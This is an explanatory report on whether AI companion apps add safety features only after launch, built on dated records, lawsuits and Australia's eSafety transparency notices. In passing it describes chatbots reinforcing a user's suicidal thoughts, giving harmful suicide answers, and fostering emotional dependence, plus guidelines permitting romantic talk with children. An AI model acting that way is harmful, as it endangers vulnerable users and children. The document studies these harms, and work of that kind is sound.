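# Safety features in AI companion apps: whether they come after launch, and what designing for safety first would involve

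## Companion apps, their safeguards and the idea of safety by design

An AI companion app mainly offers an ongoing relationship with a chatbot character, which may play a friend, a confidant or a romantic partner. Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Nomi are among the best known. They run on large language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT. Some people also use ChatGPT and other general-purpose chatbots for company, but companies sell those for many tasks. *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) describes companion chatbots as conversational agents for sustained social interaction, usually in the form of a lasting persona with a name, a history, a manner and a relationship to the user.

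A series of deaths has made these apps controversial. Fraser and colleagues list, among others, the suicide of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III after sustained romantic interaction with a Character.AI persona, and the death of a Belgian father whose exchanges with a Chai chatbot had reinforced his suicidal thoughts. They treat such cases as warnings of how serious harm might come about, but note that the cases do not establish general causation. Critics also accuse the companies of launching first and adding protections only when a death, a lawsuit or a regulator forces them to. Assessing that charge requires knowing how the apps work and where protections could go.

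### A first week with a romantic character

The following user is invented. The features come from the five popular apps that Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) went through screen by screen in *Playing Games with My Heart*, and from the list of typical features in Fraser and colleagues' paper.

On Monday Daniel, who is 23, downloads an app and answers questions about his mental health and what he wants from a companion. He then creates a companion called Mara, choosing her face, voice, age and background story. By Tuesday the app has stored his sister's name and his dread of a review at work, and it sends him a message mentioning both before he has opened it. On Wednesday he finds Mara's diary, which makes it seem that she was busy while the app was closed. On Thursday the conversation turns romantic. On Friday he pays for a subscription, which gives him features that free users don't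 get. At 2 a.m. on Sunday he types that he can't see the point of going on.

What appears on his screen next depends on choices the company made, or failed to make, at many points. A safeguard is any feature, rule or process meant to prevent or limit harm to users, and the company can put one in place at any of these points.

### Where a safeguard can sit

The earliest point at which a developer can build in safety is before training, by removing material such as child sexual abuse imagery or encouragement of suicide from the text and images a model will learn from. Many companion companies don't choose this data because they build on models trained by others. *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, a report on Chai, Character.AI, Chub AI and Nomi by Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, notes that such a company may not know what its model learned from. In the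 regulator's view, the company can still filter the model's inputs and outputs, and is responsible for doing so.

The next stage is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, specialised set of examples. Developers use it to shape how a model behaves, and it can teach both warmth and a steady answer to someone in distress. Some companies fine-tune on their own users' conversations, which makes replies feel more personal, but the model also learns from conversations that went badly unless someone filters them out first.

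Much of Mara exists only in a system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's messages. A company can write limits into these instructions. Nomi told eSafety that it had added a hidden instruction to the "Boundaries" section of every character, telling the model to reject child sexual exploitation and encouragement of self-harm. Decisions about anthropomorphic design (presenting a chatbot as having human feelings, needs, a body or a life) also take effect largely through the system prompt. For example, the company can decide whether Mara claims to have missed Daniel.

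Alongside the persona, a companion app has a memory that stores personal details and feeds them back into later conversations. This is much of why the character seems to know the user. The obvious protections are limits on what the app keeps and a way for users to inspect and delete it. The app could also use memory more directly for safety, by storing a signal of risk and carrying it over from one night to the next. A filter that checks one message at a time has no access to what the user wrote days earlier.

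Apps can also check the user's messages. The simplest check looks for words on a list of forbidden or worrying terms. It would probably miss Daniel's sentence, which contains no word for suicide. A classifier, a model that labels messages, is more likely to detect what he means. The label can trigger a crisis response, which is what the app says and does when a user shows signs of suicide or self-harm, such as giving a helpline number, changing its tone or ending the role-play. Chai, for example, told eSafety that it passes flagged messages to a different model specially trained to handle them. Some systems also track the mood of a conversation over time (sentiment analysis) to catch a gradual decline.

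Checks on the model's replies are separate from checks on users' messages, because an innocent message can still lead to a dangerous reply. A classifier reads the reply before the user sees it, and blocks or replaces it if necessary.

The interface has room for many more safeguards. Age assurance, which covers any method of checking, estimating or inferring a user's age, usually happens when a user first enters the app. After that, the app may show reminders that the character is an AI, a button for reporting a bad reply, or a notice about time spent, which Character.AI's version for under-18s showed after an hour. The interface can also work against users through dark patterns, which Rauh and colleagues define as designs that manipulate choices or information to the designer's benefit and at the user's expense, whatever the designer intended. Payment makes this problem more serious, since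 the app can present a sales offer when the user is most attached. Payment safeguards include spending limits, easy cancellation and a rule against selling anything during a crisis.

The last safeguard is the staff who answer users' reports, investigate hard cases and check whether the automated safeguards still work. eSafety says automated detection needs constant testing and human reviewers who can correct it and hear appeals.

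These layers address different kinds of harm. Fraser and colleagues separate "locks and blocks", such as age gates and content filters, from measures aimed at the relationship itself. Suppose Mara pleads with Daniel every night not to log off. No single message would trigger a filter, but together the messages may encourage emotional overreliance, a dependence on the chatbot for comfort or judgement that crowds out other people or is hard to stop. A company could address that through the chatbot's persona, memory and interface.

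### How many apps, and how many users

Rauh and colleagues cite a press report that counted 16 active companion apps in 2022, 86 in 2024 and 337 in July 2025. Brigham, Qin and Kohno (2026) counted more, 489, in *Examining Risks in the AI Companion Application Ecosystem*. In October 2025 they searched Apple's and Google's app stores for "AI Companion", "AI Girlfriend" and "AI Boyfriend", which returned 881 listings. They kept only apps that advertised a persistent social character, open-ended conversation and replies from a generative model, which ruled out ChatGPT and similar tools. They also dropped apps whose characters were there only for tasks, such as a dating coach, and merged the 70 apps that appeared in both stores.

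The figure of 337 counts active apps, while 489 counts store listings that match a description, whether or not anyone uses them, so the difference between them does not measure three months of growth. Brigham and colleagues also left out services that run only on the web. Even so, the number of companion apps is clearly growing. This matters for safety because rules or habits that take hold at the four or five famous companies may never reach the several hundred others.

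The number of apps is a poor guide to how many people use them. *International AI Safety Report First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) notes that some companion services report tens of millions of active users. Estimates for the population at large come only from surveys, and the surveys of teenagers appear to contradict each other. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025), a study for the American advocacy group Common Sense Media, found that 72% of US teenagers had used an AI companion at least once and that 52% used one at least a few times a month. *Talking to machines* (Herbert, Lister and colleagues, 2026) found that 8% of Australian children aged 10 to 17 had ever used one.

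Most of the gap comes from how the researchers defined "companion". In the American survey, Robb and Mann defined companions by use, telling their 1,060 respondents, aged 13 to 17, that they were "like digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want". The examples included ChatGPT or Claude when someone used them in that way, and the teenagers decided for themselves whether their own use qualified. In the Australian survey, Herbert and colleagues had 1,950 children pick the apps they had used from a list, and sorted the apps by how each company marketed them. A girl who confides in ChatGPT every evening would therefore count as a companion user in the first survey but as an assistant user in the second.

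The Australian data allow a rough check on this explanation. Some 79% of the children had used an assistant or a companion, and 54% of those had done so for personal or social reasons, such as talking about feelings or asking what to do in a situation. Counting all of that as companion use would raise the headline figure fivefold, to about 43% of all the children. The rest of the gap may have several sources. Age is a minor one, since companion use among Australians aged 13 to 17 was still only 10%. The Australian children came from an online panel and joined through a parent, and Herbert and colleagues acknowledge that some may have hidden their use. The American figure of 72% also includes a good deal of casual contact. When Robb and Mann asked how teenagers used or viewed AI companions, 46% chose "as a tool or program" and 33% reported social interaction or relationships of some kind.

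That 33% is probably the better estimate of companionship among American teenagers. For how many Australian children have tried the products that regulators usually mean by companion apps, the 8% is more accurate. Even the marketing definition measures companionship imperfectly, because only 45% of the Australian children who had used a companion app reported a personal use for it.

Newer surveys need the same care:

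- Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) put the share of Americans aged 9 to 17 who had used an AI chatbot at 67%. Among those who used AI of any kind, 37% had discussed feelings or personal problems with it.
- Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reported use by 73% of American 13-year-olds, but its question covered chatbots and companions together.
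- Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, described a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, in which 33% said they had an AI companion.

Safety may depend more on who uses companion apps than on how many people use them. In the Australian survey, 17% of children with a diagnosed mental health condition had used a companion app, compared with 7% of children without a disability. Among teenagers who were gay, bisexual or otherwise sexually diverse, 27% had used one, compared with 8% of straight teenagers, though the sexually diverse group included only 96 people. Of all the children surveyed, 2% had used a companion app whose terms restricted it to adults.

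### Safety by design

Safety by design means identifying foreseeable harms, building protections into a product before release, and then maintaining them. Australia's eSafety Commissioner did the most to establish it as a policy for online services, starting an initiative under that name in 2018 and publishing its principles in 2019. Under these principles, providers are responsible for safety, users should have power and autonomy over their own experience, and companies should be transparent and accountable.

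The idea of safety by design dates back at least to the 1970s, when Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the British chemical company ICI, argued that plants should avoid holding large stocks of dangerous material rather than surround them with alarms and valves. "What you don't have, can't leak", he said. In the 1990s Ann Cavoukian, the privacy commissioner of Ontario, developed a similar approach called "privacy by design", the principle that engineers should prevent intrusions in advance. The European Union later included a version of it in its data protection law.

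Kletz's question applies quite well to Mara. Before drafting a warning about dependence, her designers could ask whether she needs a diary that suggests a life between conversations. Reconsidering a feature is different from adding a filter, and it is much easier before launch than after a million people have grown fond of the diary.

The analogy is limited because a chemical engineer knows how a given substance behaves under pressure, whereas a language model can answer the same message in different ways, and a user's attachment may take months to form. Fraser and colleagues argue that the risks of companion chatbots are hard to predict because they emerge from billions of everyday interactions. Red-teaming, or deliberately probing a system for unsafe behaviour, can expose a model that provides methods of self-harm, but it is less likely to show how a year with Mara affects Daniel. The definition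 therefore has to include maintenance, and any verdict on a company depends heavily on what counts as "foreseeable".

### Three claims in one word

Calling safety an "afterthought" combines claims about timing, resources and priorities. One of these claims could be true of a company even if the others are not, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

*Safeguards arrive late.* This claim holds for any safeguard that began working after the public could first use the product. Lateness alone proves little, since every maintained product gains protections over time and nobody can block a harm that nobody has imagined. It counts against a company when the harm was foreseeable at launch, as suicidal messages surely were for products marketed as an antidote to loneliness.

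*Safeguards get few resources.* The relevant evidence is staff, money, testing, and the share of a company's models that its filters cover. Raw numbers can mislead. Nomi told eSafety that it had seven employees in total, so it is not surprising that it had no moderation department, while a team that sounds large may be tiny relative to the number of users. A company's small size explains why it has few resources for safeguards, but not whether a company that small should be running such a service.

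The most serious claim, and the hardest to prove, is that *companies choose engagement over safeguards when the two conflict*. The motive is easy to find. Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) cited figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz in which companion apps averaged more than ten times as many user sessions a month as general assistant apps. But a motive doesn't prove that a company acted on it, and many safeguards involve no conflict. Blocking child abuse images, for example, drives away no customer a company could want. Better tests of the claim are safeguards that would shorten conversations or weaken the user's attachment, such as a limit on late-night use, or a Mara who lets Daniel say goodnight and suggests that he ring his sister. Outsiders can see which design a company shipped, but to learn what it rejected and why, they generally need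 its internal documents or the results of its own experiments.

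## Dated records of when safeguards were added

The claim that safeguards come late is the easiest of the three to check from outside a company, because it requires only the dates of a product's public release, of each safeguard's introduction, and of the events shortly before each safeguard.

| Product and opening | Protections at opening | Later safeguard | Months after opening | Event shortly before |
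|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, September 2022 | "Made up" disclaimer, AI label, some work against racial bias | Self-harm pop-up and hourly notice, October 2024 | 25 | Lawsuit over Sewell Setzer III's death |
| Character.AI | | Separate model for teenagers, December 2024 | 27 | Lawsuit by two Texas families |
| Character.AI | | Weekly report for parents, March 2025 | 30 | No single event; two lawsuits already filed |
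| Character.AI | | End of open-ended chat for under-18s, November 2025 | 38 | New lawsuits, a federal inquiry, a Senate bill |
| Replika, November 2017 | Unclear | Removal of erotic talk, February 2023 | 63 | Order from Italy's data protection authority |
| Chai, 2021 | Unclear | Text under chats on unsafe topics, March 2023 | 15 to 26 | Reports of a Belgian user's death |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Refusal training, moderation filter | Parental controls, September 2025 | 34 | Lawsuit over Adam Raine's death |
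| ChatGPT | | Model update for users in distress, October 2025 | 35 | Same lawsuit, then the federal inquiry |
| Meta's AI characters, September 2023 | Unclear | Parental controls announced, October 2025 | 25 | Leak of internal chatbot guidelines |
| Grok's companions, July 2025 | Unclear | No clear date | – | – |

Companies announce the safeguards they add but rarely publish a list of those present at launch, so much of the second column is unclear. Character.AI has the most complete record.

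### Character.AI, from opening to auction

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, two former Google engineers, opened a test version of Character.AI to the public on 16 September 2022. Some accounts date the launch to 2021, the year they founded the company.

Tiku (2022), in *‘Chat’ with Musk, Trump or Xi*, described the product about three weeks after it opened. A line at the top of every chat read "Remember: Everything Characters say is made up!", and an "AI" button appeared next to each character's name. The characters' answers about race suggested that the company had tried to remove racial bias from the model. A Hitler chatbot had existed but was no longer available, and when Tiku asked about limits on such characters, Shazeer said the company was working on it. Tiku didn't mention a crisis response or an age check, but the product may have had them, since a newspaper article wouldn't necessarily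 list every safeguard.

The harms that later reached court were foreseeable in 2022. Shazeer told Tiku that he wanted to help the "millions of people who are feeling isolated or lonely", and both founders cited a user who said a chatbot had helped with emotional struggles. They had also co-written Google's paper on LaMDA, an earlier chatbot. The paper listed the risk that people treat a chatbot as human even when they know it is an AI. That risk weakens the founders' argument that calling the chatbots characters and labelling them as AI protected users from some of the risks.

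Over the next two years the company added some protections that are poorly documented. Fanlore, a wiki written by fans, dates the filter on sexual content to shortly after launch. This is weak evidence, but if it is right, the filter came weeks rather than years after launch. The terms of service had banned the promotion of suicide and self-harm since at least October 2023, according to Harrison Dupré's *After Teen’s Suicide, Character.AI Is Still Hosting Dozens of Suicide-Themed Chatbots*. Meanwhile, children were using the app. In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025), a mother said that Apple's store had rated it 12+ when her son downloaded it in 2023.

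In June 2024 the company released two-way voice calls with characters. Four months later it announced a pop-up that appears when someone types certain phrases. The pop-up is much simpler to build than voice calls, so a lack of technical skill hardly explains why it came later.

Setzer died in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued on 22 October, and the company published its safety update the same week. TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations* lists the measures: the self-harm pop-up with a suicide prevention line, stricter handling of content for under-18s, more prominent disclaimers, a notice after an hour of use, and the removal of a group of characters that broke the rules. The company linked to the update in a post offering condolences to Setzer's family.

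The figure of 25 months for the pop-up is based on when the company announced it, in October 2024. The company wrote that it had "recently put in place" the pop-up, so it may have switched it on earlier. If the pop-up was already running when Garcia sued, her filing can't have caused it, although her son's death might have.

The pop-up also worked poorly at first. About a week after the announcement, Harrison Dupré reported on 16 test conversations with characters that offered help with mental distress. The pop-up appeared in three of them, and only for two specific phrases. Many other plain statements of suicidal intent did not trigger it. After she sent the company questions, more phrases did. The company published nothing about that change, and the public knows of it only because she was testing the app that week.

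A safeguard announced soon after a lawsuit may not be a response to it. Two Texas families filed the second lawsuit, *Complaint for Strict Liability, Negligence, Violations of Texas’ Deceptive Trade Practices Act* (2024), on 9 December 2024. Three days later, Character.AI announced a separate model for teenagers, meant to steer away from sensitive or suggestive replies. But the company said it had developed the model over the previous month, according to Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024), so most of the work came before the Texas filing. Garcia's lawsuit is a likelier trigger. The December post also promised a self-harm pop-up that the company announced separately, so counting announcements would record the same safeguard twice.

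In March 2025, Character.AI introduced Parental Insights, a weekly report on a child's average daily time in the app, the characters the child talked to most, and the time spent with each. According to THE Journal's *Character.AI Rolls Out New Parental Insights Feature Amid Safety Concerns* (2025), parents could not see the conversations.

The largest change came that autumn, after new lawsuits and government scrutiny. Families filed three new complaints on 15 and 16 September 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI, Google Sued Again Over Chatbot Harm to Children* (2025). The Senate committee heard testimony on the 16th. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, was questioning seven companies about chatbots and children. On 28 October two senators announced a bill to ban such chatbots for young users. The next day Character.AI said that it would end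 open-ended chat for under-18s and introduce a new age-assurance system. It first limited under-18s to two hours a day and planned to tighten the limit over the following weeks, according to Nolan's *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (2025). The eSafety Commissioner gives 25 November 2025 as the date the company's ban took effect, 38 months after Character.AI opened.

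The company already required American users to be at least 13. The new rule raised the minimum age for open-ended chat and came with a new means of enforcement. It affected about 10% of the app's 20 million users, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The company said regulators had asked how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". In saying so, it accepted that filtering messages does not deal with every risk of the relationship itself.

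Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, thought Character.AI should have set the age limit at launch. In Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*, she called it a "classic move in the tech industry's playbook", in which a company launches globally and makes small changes after people have been harmed. As the families' lawyer, she had an interest in saying so, but the 2022 interview supports the claim that the company could have foreseen the problem.

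### The settlements and the bankruptcy

Google rehired both of Character.AI's founders and licensed the company's technology in 2024. On 7 January 2026, the two companies agreed to settle with Garcia. The federal court in Florida dismissed her case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Families from Texas, Colorado, New York and other states also settled. A CNN report carried in Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026) counted five settled cases.

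Nolan (2026) noted in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* that the companies did not disclose the settlements' terms and that the court filings contain no admission of liability. The settlements therefore don't establish that the app caused any of the deaths, or that earlier safeguards would have prevented them. They also ended the cases before a trial could show when the company first knew of the danger.

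Character Technologies, the company behind Character.ai, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to the court notice in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). A photo caption in the CNN report gives the date as 13 October. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and said it would close the platform if nobody made a workable bid.

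Character.AI's finances suggest that neither neglecting safety nor turning teenagers away was the main cause of its bankruptcy. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) reports figures that the news site 404 Media took from the chief executive's court declaration. Between January and August 2026 the company spent $56.1 million on computing, or about $7 million a month, but its revenue from all sources had never exceeded $5.3 million in a month. By the company's own account, lawsuits and regulators added to the pressure.

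The sale of Character.AI has brought another late safeguard, the exclusion of minors' accounts and data. In November, 42 state attorneys general moved to block the sale because of what children had told the chatbots. They counted 2.1 million minors' accounts among more than 21 million American ones, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. On 2 December, Character.AI named the winning bidder, a newly formed company called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, which had bid more than $32 million. Adults' chat histories will move to the new owner so that adults can keep using their accounts. No accounts or data of under-18s will be transferred, the company said in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The court has scheduled a hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December.

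### The other five products

In February 2023, more than five years after Replika opened, Italy's data protection authority barred it from using Italians' personal data, citing risks to emotionally vulnerable people and the exposure of minors to sexual conversation. Within days Luka, the company behind Replika, stopped the chatbot from engaging in erotic talk. The speed of the change, and the fact that the authority's order addressed the same feature, are strong evidence that the order caused it. The change was also blunt, since it removed the feature for adults to deal with a problem about children, and it distressed many users who had grown attached. Luka later restored erotic talk for people who had joined before February, so a record of safeguards needs end dates as well as start dates.

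Chai opened in 2021. In March 2023 the widow of a Belgian man said he had died by suicide after six weeks of intensive conversations with a character on the app. Chai then added text that appeared beneath the chat when a user raised an unsafe topic. Soon afterwards, a Vice reporter asked the chatbot directly for help with suicide and still received harmful answers. In March 2026 eSafety found that Chai had not been directing users to support services when it detected self-harm in their messages. The 2023 text may never have included a referral, or Chai may have dropped it. Either way, the date Chai added the text is little evidence of how well its users were protected in later years.

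ChatGPT is a useful comparison because OpenAI built in some safeguards before release. It had trained the model to refuse certain requests, and it ran a filter meant to warn about or block some kinds of unsafe content. Measures for parents and for people in distress came much later. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI in August. OpenAI released parental controls the next month. In late October it updated the default model to respond better to psychosis, mania, suicidal thoughts and emotional reliance on AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Character.AI tighten safety after chatbot-linked suicides*. A company can therefore have protections against dangerous content at launch but not add protections against a harmful relationship with the chatbot until much later.

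Internal Meta guidelines that Reuters obtained in 2025 suggested that the company's chatbots could hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta said the examples were inaccurate and that it had removed them. In October 2025 it announced that parents would be able to block their children from talking to AI characters on Facebook, Instagram and the Meta AI app, as Nolan reported that month. The 25 months in the table run to this announcement, and Meta planned to release the controls in early 2026. The guidelines suggest that someone at the company had considered how chatbots should talk to children but had set the limits badly, rather than overlooking the issue.

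The record of added safeguards is sparsest for Grok's companions, which Elon Musk's company xAI introduced in July 2025. The clearest dated change at Grok was to image generation, which xAI restricted to paying users in January 2026 after people had used it to make sexual deepfakes. That restriction also followed a scandal, but it didn't change how the companions talk.

### How much the dates prove

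A safeguard that follows a lawsuit may have another cause, such as work already under way, a bill in Congress or a competitor's announcement. From October 2024 onwards, Character.AI had nearly always faced a recent lawsuit, inquiry or critical news report, so almost anything it released would have come shortly after one. A fair test would compare how often safeguards appeared in the weeks after such events with how often they appeared in other weeks. A better test would compare Character.AI with similar apps that nobody had sued. For the ban on under-18 chat, the evidence of cause is stronger than timing alone, because the company itself cited questions from regulators.

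Comparing dates across companies gives better evidence of whether the harm was foreseeable. The international press reported the Belgian Chai user's death in March 2023, and Chai responded with a cheap remedy, a text beneath the chat. Its rival Character.AI did not announce its own self-harm pop-up until October 2024, 19 months later. Whatever prompted that pop-up, it is hard to argue that nobody in the industry could have foreseen the harm after March 2023.

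A history drawn from press releases can also understate safety work, because it leaves out good filters that companies built before launch and improvements they didn't announce. Users notice unannounced changes but can't reliably explain them, since a stricter filter and a cheaper model can look much the same to them. In 2024, 404 Media interviewed Character.AI users who thought their characters had changed and blamed the filters. In 2026, 404 Media reported that the company had introduced new content restrictions and age verification around the time it replaced several popular models. One user found the new model "lobotomized".

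The choice of products is a bigger weakness. All six are famous, several partly because people died, and reporters and lawyers have searched their histories for failures. Hundreds of smaller apps have had no such attention. Some may have launched with sound protections and stayed out of the news as a result, while others may still have none because no lawsuit has forced them to add any. The table therefore can't show whether most companion apps add safeguards late.

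### The missing rate, and how to measure it

No study appears to measure how often companion apps across the market add safeguards only after launch. The closest systematic work covers responses to AI incidents of every kind. In *When AI Fails, What's Next*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) started with 9,705 entries from three public databases of AI incidents, each represented by one news article. They used a language model to extract the actions that people or organisations reportedly took after the incidents, and were able to classify 6,893 entries.

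The researchers began with an existing list of ways to reduce AI risks and found that it left out much of what happens after something goes wrong. They added four categories: corrections and restrictions, legal and regulatory action, financial measures, and avoidance or denial. Depending on the database, 77% to 81% of the classified entries contained at least one response in these new categories. Separating denial from correction is useful for companion apps. Meta did both in its reply to the leaked guidelines, calling the examples inaccurate and also saying it had removed them.

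However, these figures don't measure how often safeguards come late, because every entry starts with an incident and a product that never made the news can't appear. The study counts responses, not the months between a launch and a safeguard. It also doesn't check whether anyone carried out the reported action. An announced commitment can count as a response, so Meta's parental controls could have qualified months before any parent could use them.

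A sound count would start with a sample of apps chosen without regard to scandal, and Brigham and colleagues' list of 489 apps is a reasonable source. A random draw should include extra apps from the most popular ones, since their failures reach more people. The list covers only apps that were in the stores in October 2025, so researchers would also need older store listings to find apps that had already closed.

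They would also need a fixed list of safeguards, written before anyone looked at the results. It might include:

- a crisis response to suicidal messages
- age assurance stronger than typing in a birth date
- a filter on sexual content for minors
- a reminder that the character is an AI
- a way to report a harmful reply
- a limit on sales offers during a crisis

Each item needs a rule for what counts, so that a pop-up that responds to two phrases and misses a dozen others does not get the same mark as one that works. The list should also give separate dates for a safeguard's announcement and release, and record when it disappears.

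Researchers who leave out apps that never add a safeguard can greatly overstate the share that had it at launch. In a hypothetical set of 100 apps, 40 launch with a crisis response, 15 add one later, 20 close without ever having one, and 25 are still running without one. Someone who counted only the 55 apps that ever had one would report that 73% had it at launch, but the share among all 100 apps is 40%.

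Survival analysis, a method that medical researchers use to study how long patients live, deals with this problem. It estimates the share of apps still lacking a safeguard *t* months after launch:

S(t) = S(0) × (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … × (1 − dₜ/nₜ)

S(0) is the share of apps that launched without the safeguard. For each month, *n* is the number of apps that are still open and still lack the safeguard at the start of the month, and *d* is the number that add it during the month. In the invented example, S(0) is 0.6. If six of the 60 apps without a crisis response add one in the first month, the share still without one falls to 0.6 × (1 − 6/60), or 0.54. An app that closes drops out of *n* from then on, but its earlier months without the safeguard still count. The method assumes that apps that close would have added safeguards at about the same pace as those that stay open, which may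 be wrong if failing companies neglect safety first.

The dates are the hardest part to establish. Archived web pages can show when a company changed its terms, help pages or age rating, and some services already collect such changes. ConductAtlas' *Content Moderation Commitment* page for Character.AI, for example, notes 28 documented changes at the company within 30 days, so an archive that saved one copy a year would miss many of them. But policies record only what a company promised. Character.AI's terms banned the promotion of suicide while its users were building characters around suicide.

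Old copies of an app would show its buttons, notices and age screens, but not how its chatbot behaved. In most companion apps the model runs on the company's servers, and the company can replace it without changing the app on the phone. Much of the record of how chatbots responded to users in crisis is probably lost. Researchers could build a reliable record from now on by sending the same test messages to every app in the sample each month, starting on launch day for new apps, and saving the replies.

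## What companies and developers have disclosed about their safety work

Outsiders depend on disclosure to learn how many people worked on a safeguard and what a company put ahead of it, because the dates in the record don't show either. Companies have disclosed most when someone compelled them to. The resulting evidence varies in weight. Regulators reach findings after an investigation, and a company's admission that it lacked a safeguard is credible because it goes against the company's interests. Allegations in a lawsuit may be accurate, but they carry less weight until a court rules on them.

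### The Australian notices

On 16 October 2025, eSafety sent legal notices to Character.AI, Chai, Chub AI and Nomi asking how they had protected children between 1 July and 30 September. eSafety can enforce such notices with civil penalties of up to $825,000 a day, according to Digital Watch's *Australia demands answers from AI chatbot providers over child safety*. The four were among the most popular companion apps with Australian children, and eSafety stressed that choosing them did not mean it thought them worse than others.

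The table gives some of the main answers, which eSafety published in March 2026. The last two rows leave out models that the regulator did not expect to have these checks, such as text-to-speech models.

| | Character.AI | Chai | Chub AI | Nomi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust and safety staff | 37 | 6.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Action against users found to be under age | Permanent ban or suspension | None | Permanent ban or suspension | Permanent ban or suspension |
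| Referral to support for self-harm | Yes | No, but Chai's answers mention "resources" | No | No |
| Red-teaming | All models in use | All models, before and after release | Some models | Some models |
| Models with a self-harm check on users' messages | All | Half | None | Half |
| Models with a self-harm check on replies | All | Two-thirds | None | 17% or 83% |

None of the four had robust age assurance. They relied on the age a user typed in or on app store ratings, and Apple's store enforced its ratings only if a parent had turned on parental controls. Character.AI had the most extensive protections for teenagers, including a separate model, stricter classifiers, a narrower choice of characters and reports for parents. But a 14-year-old who entered an adult's birth date got none of them. The bans on under-age users have the same weakness, because a company that only asks for a birth date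 will rarely learn that the answer was false.

Character.AI's 37 safety staff included 16 moderators, 11 of them contractors, and five engineers who spent at least half their time on safety. With about 20 million monthly users, the company had one moderator for every 1.25 million people, though most conversations never need a moderator. Over the three months, Character.AI confirmed 5,333 reports of pornography, child sexual exploitation or self-harm, which is about five per moderator per working day. That workload looks manageable, but the figure leaves out reports that moderators examined and rejected.

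Reports are a poor measure of harm, however, because a user who is attached to a character and alone with it has little reason to report it. A company that waits for complaints may therefore need few moderators and still miss a great deal of harm. Nomi confirmed only four reports in the same categories. It told eSafety that its seven employees spent time on safety, but none had a dedicated safety role. Chai's figure of 6.5 included both moderators and engineers who spent up to 40% of their time on safety.

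### What the companies checked for

The answers on crisis response are harder to interpret than they appear in the table. eSafety listed Chai among the companies that did not direct users to support, but Chai said its separate model for flagged messages provided "resources and de-escalation" for self-harm. Both statements could be true if the model replied sympathetically but did not direct the user to a particular service.

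Character.AI referred users to support, but for adults the referral depended on a list of terms, so it would probably miss a message like Daniel's. For under-18s, an additional classifier checked the chatbot's replies. Chub AI did not check users' messages for self-harm.

None of the four used sentiment analysis to detect when a conversation was gradually getting darker. Chai called it "a technically inappropriate tool for fiction storytelling" and said it preferred to classify what the user was trying to do. The objection is reasonable, since a user may be writing a sad story without being sad. Nomi argued that a well-trained language model learns to recognise and respond to distress without a separate system. Character.AI said it was developing a sentiment tool.

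The companies' checks on training data were better than their other answers might suggest. Chai reported using classifiers on the initial training data of all the relevant models it owned, and Character.AI reported the same for nearly all of its own. Nomi and Chub AI did no initial training themselves. Chai, Character.AI and Nomi fine-tuned models on users' conversations, and all three reported some screening for harmful material at that stage. Chub AI reported no screening for self-harm or pornography in its fine-tuning data.

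eSafety withheld the number of models each company used, but the percentages of models with checks would fit nine models at Chai and six at Nomi. If so, adding a filter to one model would change the figure by 11 percentage points at Chai or 17 at Nomi. The figures also give equal weight to a model that handles most conversations and one that hardly anyone uses. Nomi's proprietary model was among those that did not check messages for self-harm, so the figure of one half may overstate the share of Nomi's conversations that were checked.

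eSafety's figures for Nomi's replies are also inconsistent. The text gives 17% as the share of models without a self-harm check, while the description of the accompanying chart gives 17% as the share with one. Nomi either checked almost all its models' replies for self-harm or almost none.

### Testing before release

Some of the answers suggest that safety work doesn't always come after launch. Chai said it red-teamed each model before releasing it, and Nomi said it had held back models that failed red-team checks for self-harm. If so, both companies did some safety work before users got a new model, even if the app itself had been open for years. Nomi also tested its own model for self-harm and child exploitation with thousands of beta testers. Testing on that scale can reveal failures that a small staff would miss, but members of the public are then the first to encounter them.

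Chub AI red-teamed some of its models and changed nothing as a result, possibly because the tests found no problems. The company had no filter on any model's replies. It told eSafety that it relied instead on choosing models it thought less likely to produce adult content.

eSafety also asked for each tool's error rate, the share of cases it gets wrong. Chub AI had no figures. Nomi had stopped recording them for some tools and didn't know them for others. Chai described its error rates only as high, medium or low. Character.AI said it measured precision and recall, which are the share of flagged messages that deserved a flag and the share of harmful messages that the tool caught. The regulator did not judge how well any of the tools worked. A filter covering every model may still miss most of what it is supposed to catch.

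### Neglect without a conflict

Reporting child sexual exploitation material to the authorities doesn't conflict with keeping users engaged, so companies' answers about it help show whether safety gaps come from inattention or a preference for engagement. Neither Chai nor Nomi said it reported such material, although American companies are legally required to report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Character.AI reported images that matched databases of known material, but not new material it detected in users' prompts. Nomi suspended users for seven days if they repeatedly tried to generate such material, which eSafety considered inadequate.

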